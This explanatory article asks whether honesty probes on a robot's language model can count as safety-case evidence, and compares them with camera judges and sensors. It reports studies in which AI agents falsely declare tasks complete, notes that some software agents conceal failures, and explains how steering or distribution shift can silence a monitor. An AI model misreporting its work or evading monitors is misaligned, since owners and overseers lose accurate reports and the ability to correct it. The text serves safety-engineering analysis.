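# Can monitors that read a language model's internal states count as evidence that a robot is safe?

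## Safety arguments, robots run by language models, and monitors of internal states

Some robots now take instructions, plan their steps and talk to people through a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Researchers can read part of what such a model computes internally and can train small classifiers, called probes, to raise an alarm when the model's words do not match that activity. Safety engineers expect the maker of a dangerous machine to produce an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, they call it a safety case. Whether a probe's readings belong in a robot's safety case depends on what claim they would support.

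An owner leaving home might tell a robot to turn off the hob. The robot goes to the kitchen, reaches for a knob and reports that the hob is off. If the report is false, a burner stays on in an empty house, and the likely harms are a fire, burns to whoever comes home first or, if a gas flame has gone out, a room full of gas. An owner who heard that the robot had failed would go back and turn the hob off by hand, so the false report removes the only remaining safeguard. The danger is the same whether the robot misread the knob or its language model produced a report that contradicted its own internal state, but the cause strongly affects which tools could catch the failure.

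No manufacturer can promise that the robot will never fumble a knob, so it would have to argue that, in the homes for which it sells the robot, cases where the robot reports success but leaves a burner on are rare enough, and discovered soon enough, for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

### How a safety case is built

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) describes an argument as a connected series of claims that establish an overall claim, each resting on further claims until the chain ends in evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case accompanies a system from the start of development to its decommissioning,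 and that evidence needs an argument to tie it to a claim. They criticize one published framework for AI systems because it places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for arguing that an autonomous machine is safe. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This is split into one claim about operation inside a defined set of conditions (the operating domain) and another about what happens when the system strays outside them. Inside the domain, the maker has to show that it has sufficiently mitigated every hazardous scenario. The template depends on somebody having already settled what "sufficiently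 safe" means, which nobody should take for granted with a household robot.

The quality of the safety case can depend on how finely the maker describes the domain. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain model lists "doors" and "walls" but not their material, so nobody considers translucent ones, which some sensors cannot detect. Listing "hobs" would be just as coarse, because a gas hob with knobs, a ceramic hob that stays hot for minutes after the power goes off, and an induction hob with a touch panel all look different to a camera when they are on. The guidance also has a standard form for a hazardous scenario, which combines an operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment, and a decision by the system. For the hob, the operating scenario would be that the robot has tried to turn off a burner at its owner's request, the state of the environment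 would be that the burner is still on and nobody is in the room, and the decision would be to report success.

The manufacturer might make three sub-claims about that hazard: the robot turns the correct control fully off in nearly all attempts; when an attempt fails, the robot seldom reports success; and when it does wrongly report success, something else detects the failure before the pan catches fire. To test any of these, engineers could run thousands of trials with a power meter on the hob, and the logs would be the evidence. The argument is the reasoning that leads from logs in test kitchens to a claim about customers' kitchens: the test hobs represent the hobs on the market, the lighting was no better than in ordinary homes, and the robot on sale runs the same software as the robot in the trials.

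Engineers commonly write such a case in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a diagram of shapes and arrows. It can't contain loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has fewer types of parts. In the version described in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), arguments are rules that connect what is known or assumed to a claim. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim trees, which are closely related to CAE, as a simplified GSN. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

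| Role | In GSN | In CAE | In the hob example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker asserts | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | The robot seldom reports a burner off when it is on |
| Why the lower parts suffice | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Test kitchens represent customers' kitchens |
| Supporting material | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Power-meter logs from the trials |
| Conditions for the reasoning to hold | Context, or assumption (oval marked A) | Side claim | The software has not changed since the trials |
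| An objection | Goal or solution with a dashed "challenges" arrow | Defeater | No trial used a touch panel |

The last row matters most for probes. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a customer's house burning down after a report of success. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for instance by showing that the power meter was faulty. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the step from evidence to claim, for instance by showing that the logs, though accurate, come only from hobs with knobs. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that reviewers can easily challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in how it is used. This mistake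 is easy to make with published results on probes, because an experiment can be sound and its numbers right even when the inference from it to a robot in a kitchen fails.

Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), reviewers either refute each defeater with evidence or sustain it. If they sustain it, the maker must change the argument or the system. The case stays incomplete until every defeater has been dismissed or accepted as a residual doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends actively searching for defeaters and recording them to counter confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that the record should include the assumptions behind each judgement, so that a change in circumstances prompts a second look. For example, if a manufacturer dismisses the touch-panel objection because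 it sells only in a country where most hobs have knobs, the dismissal no longer holds once it starts to export.

### Where a robot's report comes from

Robots use language models in two main ways. In the first, the model is a planner with tools. It turns an instruction into steps and calls other software to carry them out. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released on 30 July 2026, works like this. It talks with people, follows video, plans multi-step tasks and leaves the movements to a separate model (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Developers declare the robot's controls as tools, much as they would give a chatbot access to a search engine.

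The other arrangement is a vision-language-action model, a single network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Google DeepMind (2026) released one alongside ER 2 that controls whole humanoids "from feet to fingertips", and Parada (2026) announced a newer version on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Robots often use both kinds of model. In the pairing described by Google DeepMind (2025), the planner sent the action model an instruction in ordinary language for each step and estimated how well the task was going.

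In the hob task, the planner in a robot of this paired design might receive the owner's words as text or sound, call a navigation tool, and then ask the action model to turn the front left knob. Each call returns a result, which may be a new camera image or only a notice that the arm has stopped moving. The planner uses these results to judge whether the burner is off, then writes the owner a one-sentence report. An honesty monitor would read the planner's activations while it writes that report. A plain vision-language-action model outputs only movements, so anything the owner hears comes from another component. A probe on the action model could therefore at best look for signs that the task is failing.

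Sometimes the language model does nearly everything itself. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that gives a general-purpose model tools for moving a robot's arms, and tools named "done" and "give_up" for ending a trial. By calling "done", the model reports that it has completed the task. The researchers gave six recent models four unsafe instructions on a two-armed robot, with 20 trials of each. One instruction was to put a can of compressed air on a burner, and no model refused it in more than 5% of trials. The framework also passes every command through guards, which are ordinary software that clips a movement to the hardware's limits or aborts the trial. Guards are much easier to argue about in a safety case because they work without any information about what the model believes.

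Skill at planning tasks is not enough to show that a robot is safe either. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models as planners on tasks with a hidden danger. In one task, the robot is told to put down a knife and that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table meets the goal but endangers the child, so a safe plan puts it away in a drawer. The best planner failed to find a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, yet its plans were dangerous on about 28%. They found that the share of tasks a model completed safely was close to F × SI, where F is the share of plans that work and SI is the share that avoid danger, whether or not they work. Across 18 open-source models, F ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and grew strongly with model size, while SI stayed between 38% and 57%. These models date from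 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the ability to plan and the ability to avoid danger need separate evidence.

Planners are also weak at judging whether a task is done, which the hob report depends on. Hansen and Xu count this among the hardest problems in robotics. Their model assigned video frames to one of five stages of progress with 57.4% accuracy, better than its competitors. It did much better, at 91.3%, at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A planner like this will sometimes report success because it has misjudged the scene, and its words may then match its internal state perfectly.

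### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into small pieces and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each piece, often thousands long. These numbers are called activations, and h denotes one such list. The speaker in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* compares studying activations to a brain scan. Researchers put the model into situations that bring out the behaviour they care about, record h each time, and look for a pattern that separates the cases.

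The simplest tool for the purpose is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Training sets w and b so that p is high on recorded examples labeled "dishonest" and low on the others. The monitor raises an alarm whenever p exceeds a chosen threshold.

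Suppose a model has only two activations, and they are h = (2, 1) while it writes "the hob is off". The trained probe has weights w = (1.5, −1) and bias b = −0.5. Then w·h + b = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p = sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82. The alarm sounds if the threshold is 0.7, but if it is 0.9, the owner leaves the house without a warning.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, software adds a chosen direction v to h, scaled by a strength α:

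h' = h + αv.

With v = (−1, 1) and α = 1, the activations in the example move from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The same probe's sum becomes 1.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1, so p falls to about 0.27 and the alarm does not go off, although the hob has not changed. Steering shifts the probe's sum by α(w·v), here −2.5, whatever the model goes on to write, so a low reading after steering is no evidence that the report is honest. Showing that steering works requires checking what the robot then says and does.

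Sometimes behaviour does change. In one example from the talk, a model made up an answer when asked who was president in 2030, but said this was unknown after researchers steered it towards honesty. The speaker reports that probes and steering directions from about 128 examples in a narrow format carry over well to other settings. He also distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it internally represents as true, even if that is wrong. The owner needs the truth about the hob, which an honesty monitor can provide only when the model's internal state has the facts right.

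### Measuring a monitor

Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of real problems that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a probe gives three false reports the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four true reports the scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches two of the three false reports and wrongly flags one of the four true ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three false reports at the same false alarm rate. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm but still misses one false report.

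Researchers often prefer a single number that does not depend on the threshold, such as AUROC, which is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a false and a true report, and the false report scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

A probe's AUROC is useful for comparing it with other probes, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold or how well the monitor will perform there. For example, two probes can both have an AUROC of 0.9 if probe A ranks 90% of false reports above every true one and the other 10% below every true one, while probe B ranks all false reports above 90% of the true ones and below the other 10%. If a fleet of robots makes 10,000 reports, 50 of them false, probe A can catch 45 of the false reports with no false alarms,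 but can catch the other five only by flagging every true report too. Probe B can catch all 50, but only with 995 false alarms, and at any threshold that allows fewer it catches none. Which probe is better depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot just checks the hob again, probe B is better. If the alarm calls the owner out of a meeting, probe A is better, because people will soon switch off a monitor with so many false alarms.

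A monitor can also fail under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data engineers used to build and test it and the data it receives in use. Suppose that in real homes every score from the seven-report example were halved. The ranking would be the same and the AUROC would still be 0.92, but the highest score would be 0.45, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. New kitchens could cause such a shift, and so could a software update, because a probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of one model.

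### A test instrument or a safeguard

A manufacturer could use a probe in two different ways. The first is as a test instrument before release, when engineers could run it over thousands of trial reports and examine by hand whatever it flags. If the probe misses a false report, the power meter may still reveal it, and if it flags a true one, the engineers lose some time checking. This use supports the modest claim that they searched for false reports with the probe, among other tools, and dealt with the ones they found. Even that claim requires a known detection rate, because an absence of flags is little evidence if the probe misses most problems.

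Alternatively, the probe could go into the product as a runtime monitor, a component that watches the robot in operation and raises an alarm or triggers a safe response. The question is then whether safety depends on it. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, made similar distinctions in a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It has one set of usage levels for AI used only during development, and another for AI inside a safety-related system, whether for diagnosis or for automated decisions. A separate level covers AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A probe that sends the robot back for a second look might fit there if the kitchen hob has its own reliable cut-off. If the probe is the only thing preventing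 a false report from leading to a fire, it belongs inside the safety system. The formula for p is a few lines of code that any engineer can check, but h comes out of a deep network. According to the technical report, deep learning models are expected to fall into classes that existing safety standards cover only in part or for which no adequate methods are known.

A safeguard needs much stronger support because its detection rate goes straight into the estimate of risk. Take some invented figures: 100,000 robots each turn off a hob once a day, one attempt in 200 fails, and half of the failures end in a report of success. That makes 250 false reports a day. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% leaves 25 of them unnoticed. If distribution shift cuts the rate to 50%, it leaves 125, five times the risk in the safety case, and nothing in the monitor's own output need show that anything has changed.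 (Learned monitors do already appear in real safety cases, where their makers have to meet this problem.)

The failures may also happen together. Hawkins and colleagues expect safety engineers to look throughout development for common causes, which are single faults that disable several protections at once. A probe on the planner reads the planner's internal states, so it depends on the same camera view of the kitchen. If steam hides the burner, the planner may represent the hob as off and write that it is off, leaving the probe nothing to detect, while a power meter would still show that the hob is drawing current.

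To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of false reports, engineers need to see it catch 29 in a row, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. To show that it catches at least 99%, they need 299 in a row. At the invented rate of one false report in 400 attempts, the robot would have to make about 12,000 attempts to turn a knob for the 90% claim and 120,000 for the 99% claim, all in kitchens like the customers'. Engineers could collect false reports much faster by staging them, for instance by instructing the model to lie. The safety case would then need the further claim that the activations behind a staged false report resemble those behind a real one.

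## Robots that report success after failing a task

Engineers may not need to stage many false success reports, because current agents produce plenty unprompted. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let two leading agents control robot arms and compared the agents' claims with what physically happened. In simulation, about a quarter of the agents' success claims were false.

### What the agents claimed and what had happened

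One agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and the other was Codex running GPT-6 Astra. Both programs are built for writing software, and the researchers gave them cameras and a robot arm. The 30 tasks included setting a table, finding an egg hidden under one of three pots and inserting a graphics card. The researchers mainly wanted to know which commands an agent should have. They tried six kinds, from joint angles up to whole operations such as picking and placing. With each kind, the agent either issued one command per reply or wrote short programs, which made 12 interfaces. A thirteenth left the choice to the agent.

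An episode ended only when the agent declared the task done, gave up, or ran out of turns or time, even if it had already reached the goal. A separate scorer then judged the outcome from the logged positions of the objects and never told the agent the result. Each agent ran 1,950 simulated episodes. The analysis of claims uses the 390 episodes per agent that came from one layout of each task.

| Measure, from Bai and colleagues | Claude Code | Codex |
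|---|---|---|
| Episodes the agent declared complete | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims where the final images showed the failure (23 tasks) | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look (23 tasks) | 69.7% | 92.1% |

These percentages correspond to 96 false claims of success in 117 failures for Claude Code and 78 in 110 for Codex. Both agents also claimed success every time they succeeded, so a claim of success is weak evidence that the task was done. An observer who knew Claude Code's record would put its chance of success at 70% before hearing its report, and should raise that to only 74% after it claimed success. For Codex, the chance rises from 72% to 78%. If a robot were this unreliable, its owner would learn very little from its report that the hob was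 off.

The researchers also ran 650 episodes on a real arm, covering five of the tasks, with a human operator judging success. Claude Code succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% on the same tasks in simulation, and Codex succeeded 56.9% of the time, compared with 75.4%. The researchers don't report how often the agents claimed success on the real arm, but they describe one example in which Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps and wrongly declared the job complete. If the agents claimed success after the same share of failures as in simulation, about 56% of Claude Code's success reports on the real arm would be false, and 35% of Codex's. That is a guess, but it shows why a safety case could not simply reuse the 26% from the simulator.

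The share of failures claimed as successes can also mislead, because it can rise while the number of false reports falls. In a smaller comparison of 90 episodes per condition, Claude Code failed 38 times when it issued one command at a time and claimed success in 27 of those failures (71%). When it wrote programs, it failed 22 times and claimed success in 19 (86%). A homeowner would care more about the number of false reports per attempt, which fell by almost a third, and so would prefer the programs.

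The way the software asks for a report may strongly affect how often agents falsely claim success. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) told agents to end each attempt with a written report and a true-or-false success flag, so agents used the same call to report success or failure. GPT-6 Astra, again running in Codex, claimed success after only 3 of its 20 failures (15.0%). Claude Opus 5 did so after 34.2% or 26.8% of its failures, depending on the software around it. The Opus figures understate the problem, because many failed attempts hit a limit before the agent reported anything. When the Opus agents did make a claim after a failure, it was false nearly half the time. The tasks also differed from those of Bai and colleagues, and 20 failures is a small sample, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flag. Still, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 15% in one set-up and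 71% in another, which undermines any safety case that quotes a single false-report rate for a model.

### Finishing a task and declaring it finished

Most robot benchmarks record only whether an episode succeeded or failed. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test that scores the agent's work and its report separately. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The agent sees only what a first-person camera shows, gets no signal that an action has worked, and must end with a report such as "success", "fail", "on" or "off". One score, W, is the share of episodes that end with the world in the required state. The other, B, also requires a correct report, so W − B is the share in which the agent did the work but did not report it correctly.

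Two models with almost the same W, Doubao-Seed-1.8 at 40.4% and InternVL3.5-38B at 39.9%, had a B of 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL often reached the goal and then carried on moving about until its steps ran out. A small gap is no comfort by itself, though. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only 4.1 points, yet it made false reports in 69.9% of all episodes. It completed few tasks, so there was little finished work for it to misreport. Gemini 3.1 Pro made false reports in 24.6%. (All of these models are older than the two that Bai and colleagues tested.)

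In one group of episodes, similar to the hob question, the agent only has to look at an object and report whether it is on or off, or open or closed. GPT-5.4 had the object's state in view at the end of 92.8% of these episodes and reported it correctly in 72.0% of all episodes in the group. It therefore gave a wrong answer or none in more than a fifth of the episodes where the state was in view. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 5%.

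For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved nearer to the target nor changed anything relevant. They suggest that the model may have misjudged the scene, or that it may routinely use "success" to end an episode regardless of the evidence. They say that behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations. In principle, a probe could help, because the question is about what the model represents when it writes the report.

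Poor perception cannot explain every false report of success. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a simulated household robot and described the scene in words taken straight from the simulator. After each command to move, grab or place, the model received a text message saying whether the command had worked. One task was to swap a mug and a cube. DeepSeek V3.1 failed it in about a quarter of 306 runs and recorded success every time. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed in 34 runs over two tasks, so those runs don't show how it would report a failure.

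Shaji and colleagues call the recorded status the model's "believed" success, but they measured only what the model wrote. An honesty monitor is meant to find out whether the model believed what it wrote. The robot also stored these reports in a memory that it consulted on later runs. The researchers suspect that false reports explain why another model, Qwen3 Coder, got slightly worse at the swap as its memory filled. They want an external fact-checker, human or machine, to verify each report before the robot stores it.

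### Three explanations of a false report

Suppose the robot reports that the hob is off while a burner is still lit. The flame may have been missing from the camera images because steam hid it or the camera pointed elsewhere. The model's activations may have carried the information that the burner was lit, but the model may not have used it to write the report. Or the model may have inferred that the burner was on and still reported that it was off.

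Robot engineers have encountered the first two without using probes. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026), a retrospective on a three-year project with social robots, distinguishes evidence that a robot never acquires from evidence that is available but does not influence what it does. One of the project's robots carried coffee down a freshly mopped corridor because nothing on board could detect a wet floor, so no probe could have found the wet floor in its internal states.

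For the same reason, an honesty monitor has nothing to flag when the model did not notice the failure. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) describes an agent whose task included eating bread. The agent picked up an aubergine, ate it, inferred that it had eaten the bread, and estimated a 96% chance that it had made progress. If the model believed the aubergine was bread, it was being honest. Asking how confident it was would not have revealed the mistake either.

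Cases in which a model registers evidence of failure but doesn't use it are harder to pin down. In another of the examples, the task was to close a door and then sit down. The agent sat, noted that the door was still open, and gave a 99% probability that it had made progress. Bai and colleagues describe a similar case in which Codex had to stand dominoes in a chain leading to a bell. Codex reported that a blue domino had fallen but still declared the task complete. The researchers then gave the last camera images to the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context and asked only whether the task had succeeded. It answered that the domino nearest the pendulum was lying flat, so the chain was broken.

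That judge produced the table's figures for visible failures. Because the software returned new images after every reply that moved the arm, the figures show that the evidence usually reached the agent. They also show that GPT-6 Astra can recognize most of these failures when judging is its only job. But Codex wrote its report at the end of a long episode, while answering a different question, and the failure may not have been present in its activations then. Only measuring those activations could show whether it was, and outsiders cannot do that because both models are closed.

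Research on questions about images suggests that models may encode information that they don't use in their answers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on pairs of images in which a small edit changes the right answer. In many pairs, a trained probe could recover the new answer from the middle layers, while the last layers often favoured the answer the model had learned to expect. A robot's model could similarly favour "off" after the robot turns a knob, because that is the expected result.

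Other evidence of this kind is weaker. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) measured how far apart models' activations were for pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one, and found no sign that the distance was smaller when the model answered wrongly. But the distance only shows that the activations differed, which could happen without the model representing the banana as blue. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deeper layers gave more attention to the relevant part of the image even before a wrong answer, but attention to a region doesn't establish that the model knows what the region shows.

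Whether monitoring would catch evidence that the model didn't use therefore depends on how engineers build the monitor. A probe on the middle layers, trained to read whether a burner is on, might contradict the report. A probe trained to recognize lying might miss the error, since the model is not trying to deceive anyone. Detection would be harder still if, as Chen and colleagues suspect, the model reports "success" routinely. A model that ends every episode this way may never work out whether the burner is on, in which case its internal states would hold no answer that contradicts the report.

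Honesty monitors are designed to catch deliberate misreports, but none of these robot studies shows an agent making one. Codex mentioned the fallen domino without being asked, so it probably wasn't trying to hide it. Some software agents do conceal failed tasks, and robots running on the same models might do so too. So far, though, deliberate misreporting has the least evidence in robotics of the possible explanations, and it is the one an honesty monitor is most likely to detect.

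### Checking the world instead

The obvious alternative to a probe is an external check of the outcome, which doesn't require knowing why the report was false. Its quality varies a lot depending on what it measures.

The simplest way to catch false reports is to check each action. Bai and colleagues added software that used camera measurements and the state of the gripper to test whether each grasp and placement had worked. The software agreed with 97.3% of human-verified labels for grasps and 80.0% for placements, but it had little effect on false reports. Over 60 episodes, the agent made 14 false claims without the checks and 13 when the software reported failed actions to it. When the software also retried those actions automatically, the agent made 15. The share of failures claimed as successes fell from 87.5% without the checks to 75.0% with retries, but mainly because there were more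 failures. Two of the 32 automatic retries recovered a failed grasp. Such checks can also miss cases where every grasp and placement works but the agent builds the wrong thing.

Checking the whole task worked much better. The fresh judge caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and it wrongly rejected 4.6% of Claude Code's true claims and 1.3% of Codex's. Discarding whatever the judge rejected would cut the share of false claims from 26% to about 10% if those rates held for all of Claude Code's claims, but they probably would not, because the test excluded seven tasks. The researchers left out six because their outcomes are hard to see in a final image and the judge rejected many true completions. They also left out folding a T-shirt, at which neither agent had succeeded.

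Such judges did less well on a broader test. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. The fresh judge's balanced accuracy works out to 0.83 on Claude Code's claims and 0.90 on Codex's, though on easier tasks and with a newer model.

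Judges did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved and badly when it depended on contact. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model whose reasoning the researchers studied tended to predict success, and more reasoning did not correct this tendency. Cropping the video to the part that settled the outcome raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points. A hob knob that stops just short of "off" poses a similar problem, since the difference may be a few pixels wide.

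A power meter, or a flow sensor on the gas pipe, is the better check for the hob. But many household tasks have no such sensor, such as putting the right tablets in a pill box or wiping all the peanut residue off a chopping board. A camera judge might be able to check the tablets, but the residue does not show on camera.

### What an honesty monitor would have to add

Suppose a camera judge catches 70 of every 100 false reports and an honesty monitor catches 50. If those 50 are all among the judge's 70, the monitor adds nothing. If it instead catches half of the 30 that the judge misses, it adds 15. A safety case that already includes the judge needs the monitor's detection rate on those 30, because the monitor's overall rate could be badly misleading.

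Probes and camera judges may miss some of the same failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues combined their three best judges by majority vote, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.78, although different models often made different mistakes. A probe might do better because it is a different kind of tool. But camera judges tend to miss failures that are hard to see, and the robot's own model would often have missed them too.

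The monitor is most likely to help with failures that the model registered but the final images no longer show. In one task from Bai and colleagues, the agent has to find a coin under one of four shells and may lift only one. An agent that lifts two can still end with an image that looks like success. Its activations may represent the mistake, but the log of its commands also records it, and a few lines of ordinary software can count the lifted shells. The monitor could add information about events that the robot saw but nothing else recorded. For instance, the camera might catch a flame under the pan just before steam covers it. A judge given only the last image would see steam, while the planner might still represent the burner as lit.

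A probe could also help engineers find out, before release, why a robot's reports are false. *To See or To Please* (2026) sorts wrong answers about images by whether the model failed to perceive the image, perceived it but did not use it, or let it shift the probabilities without changing the answer, because each failure needs a different fix. If a probe can read "burner on" from the middle layers in most false reports, the maker should work on how the model turns that information into a report. If it can't, a better camera or a second look may help more, though the probe itself could be at fault.

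## A published safety case that relies on a learned monitor

At least one published safety case depends on a learned monitor, although it covers a car in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the safety case for SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes automatically for pedestrians on country roads. The monitor is a neural network that rejects camera images unlike its training data. It met its target, but it also accounted for 93% of the pedestrians that SMIRK missed within 80 metres in the final image tests. The team released the code, the images and the whole argument, and warned that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

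### The hazards and the requirements

When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a recognizer, a network that draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the contents of any box resemble the training images. A few hand-written rules then reject implausible results, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If a detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

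Borg and colleagues settled on two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake when no pedestrian is in the way, which they call ghost braking. That can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. They therefore required SMIRK to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The recognizer is there to make SMIRK brake for pedestrians, and the anomaly detector is there to prevent ghost braking.

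They turned this into testable limits. For instance, SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The limits apply only in a narrow operating domain: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, at 70 km/h or less, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The argument follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage process from the University of York. In the first stage, the maker sets out what the learned component must contribute to the whole system's safety, and in the second, derives safety requirements for the component itself. In the third and fourth, the maker justifies the data and the training. In the fifth, testers try the finished model on data not used in its development. Borg and colleagues brought in engineers for this stage from a company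 that had no part in developing the model. In the sixth, testers try the model inside the complete system. Each stage produces its own part of the argument. AMLAS calls for 34 documents, data sets and other items in all, which is a lot for a function that only has to brake for one person on an empty road.

### Building and testing the anomaly detector

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder becomes good at rebuilding the kinds of image it trained on, so a large error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. The detector averages the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and rejects the image if the result exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image passes when every rebuilt pixel is off by 0.05, which gives an error of 0.0025, and fails when every pixel is off by 0.07, which gives 0.0049.

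The team first fed the detector the whole image, but road and sky outweighed the object, so they switched to the contents of the recognizer's box, stretched to a standard shape. At close range, the errors for cylinders and people overlapped too much to tell them apart, so SMIRK doesn't use the detector for objects nearer than 10 metres. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show.

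All the images came from the simulator, which offered eight human figures and five plain solids to represent everything that isn't a person. The two networks trained on a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual, a man in business clothes and a cylinder, which served only as an example of what the recognizer should ignore. The independent testers used a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

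| Measure on the independent test images, from Borg and colleagues | Limit | Recognizer alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK exceeds the limit on false positives, so the safety case depends on it. With the detector, false positives within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, but misses rose from 210 to 2,972. About half of the original 330 were pyramids, all of which the detector rejected. Most of the rest were distant children whose boxes fitted badly, where braking would have been the right response. So the detector removed roughly 165 errors that could have led to ghost braking, but it also rejected a real person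 in 2,762 images. The test set has about 33 times as many images of people as of solids, which makes the trade look worse than it might on a road where solids were more common.

The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image runs contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3% is within that limit but exceeds the written one because of the anomaly detector. The safety case nonetheless concludes that SMIRK met every requirement.

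Of the 2,762 new misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker. Adding the detector to the recognizer raised the share of images in which he was missed from 0.08% to 3.8%. The detector worked as intended, since a construction worker does look different from three people in casual and office clothes. But the safety case lists road workers among the pedestrians SMIRK must handle. Because a single rejection lasts for the whole encounter, SMIRK could miss him in more than 3.8% of encounters.

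The developers' own tests did not reveal this problem. They used two figures who were also in casual or business casual clothes, and the detector added only 20 misses across about 101,000 images of people within 80 metres. With new figures, the added misses were about 90 times as frequent. If the independent testers had reused the developers' figures, they would not have found the problem with the construction worker.

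Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time, but it hit the pedestrian twice because the person was too close when the scenario began. In 13 further scenarios with a solid, it never braked, and it passed again when the team varied all the settings by up to 10%. The team chose the scenarios to cover combinations of conditions. If they had been a random sample, the 26 runs without ghost braking would give 95% confidence that SMIRK ignores at least 89% of such solids.

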